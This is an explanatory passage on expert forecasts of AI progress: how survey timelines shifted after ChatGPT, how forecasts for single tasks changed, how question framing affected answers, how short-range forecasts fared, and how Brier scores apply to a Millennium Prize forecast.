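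GPT-3, already a capable language model, had been available since 2020, two years before the 2022 survey. But the specialists' predicted dates barely moved until ChatGPT, which anyone could use, became famous. Either ChatGPT and GPT-4 were much better than the specialists had expected from GPT-3, or many of them hadn't looked closely at what GPT-3 could do.

For single tasks the changes were smaller and more mixed. Between 2022 and 2023 the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average change of one year. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared 18 tasks with 2016 and found later dates for 15 of them. Some of this is expected when a task is still undone after several years, but it also means that a researcher could have become more optimistic about AI in general while becoming more pessimistic about many of the listed tasks.

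The largest clear change for a single task was again for writing a best-selling novel, where the expected wait fell by about six years among people who answered the date question. The wait for publishable theorems hardly changed. In 2023 the researchers expected a machine to write a best-seller about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem, but the mathematics came first, within three years.

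Language models therefore surprised the researchers twice. The experts' 2016 forecasts about ordinary text were too cautious, and they corrected this in 2023, after seeing ChatGPT. They then assumed that a machine that wrote fluently would be good at fiction long before it was good at proofs.

The form of the question still affected the answers in 2023. Answers to the date question put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task within 17 years, while answers to the probability question implied 34 years. This gap is larger than the 13-year change between the two surveys, but it can't explain that change if it was constant, because each survey used both questions.

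Short-range forecasts have been more accurate on some measures. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters were about right on AI test scores for 2025 but underestimated revenue growth. In 2026 the test scores rose faster. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that began answering questions on 20 April. One question was about the longest tasks a model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. By 8 May a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes, already within the range of the median forecasts for the whole year.

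Experts also continued to disagree about mathematics. In a 2025 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems worth $1 million each, by 2040. Another quarter gave a 30% chance. If AI solves one by then, the more confident group's forecast will have a Brier score of 0.04 and the other group's will have 0.49. But an early solution can't show which group is better calibrated, because neither forecast can resolve as "no" before 2040.
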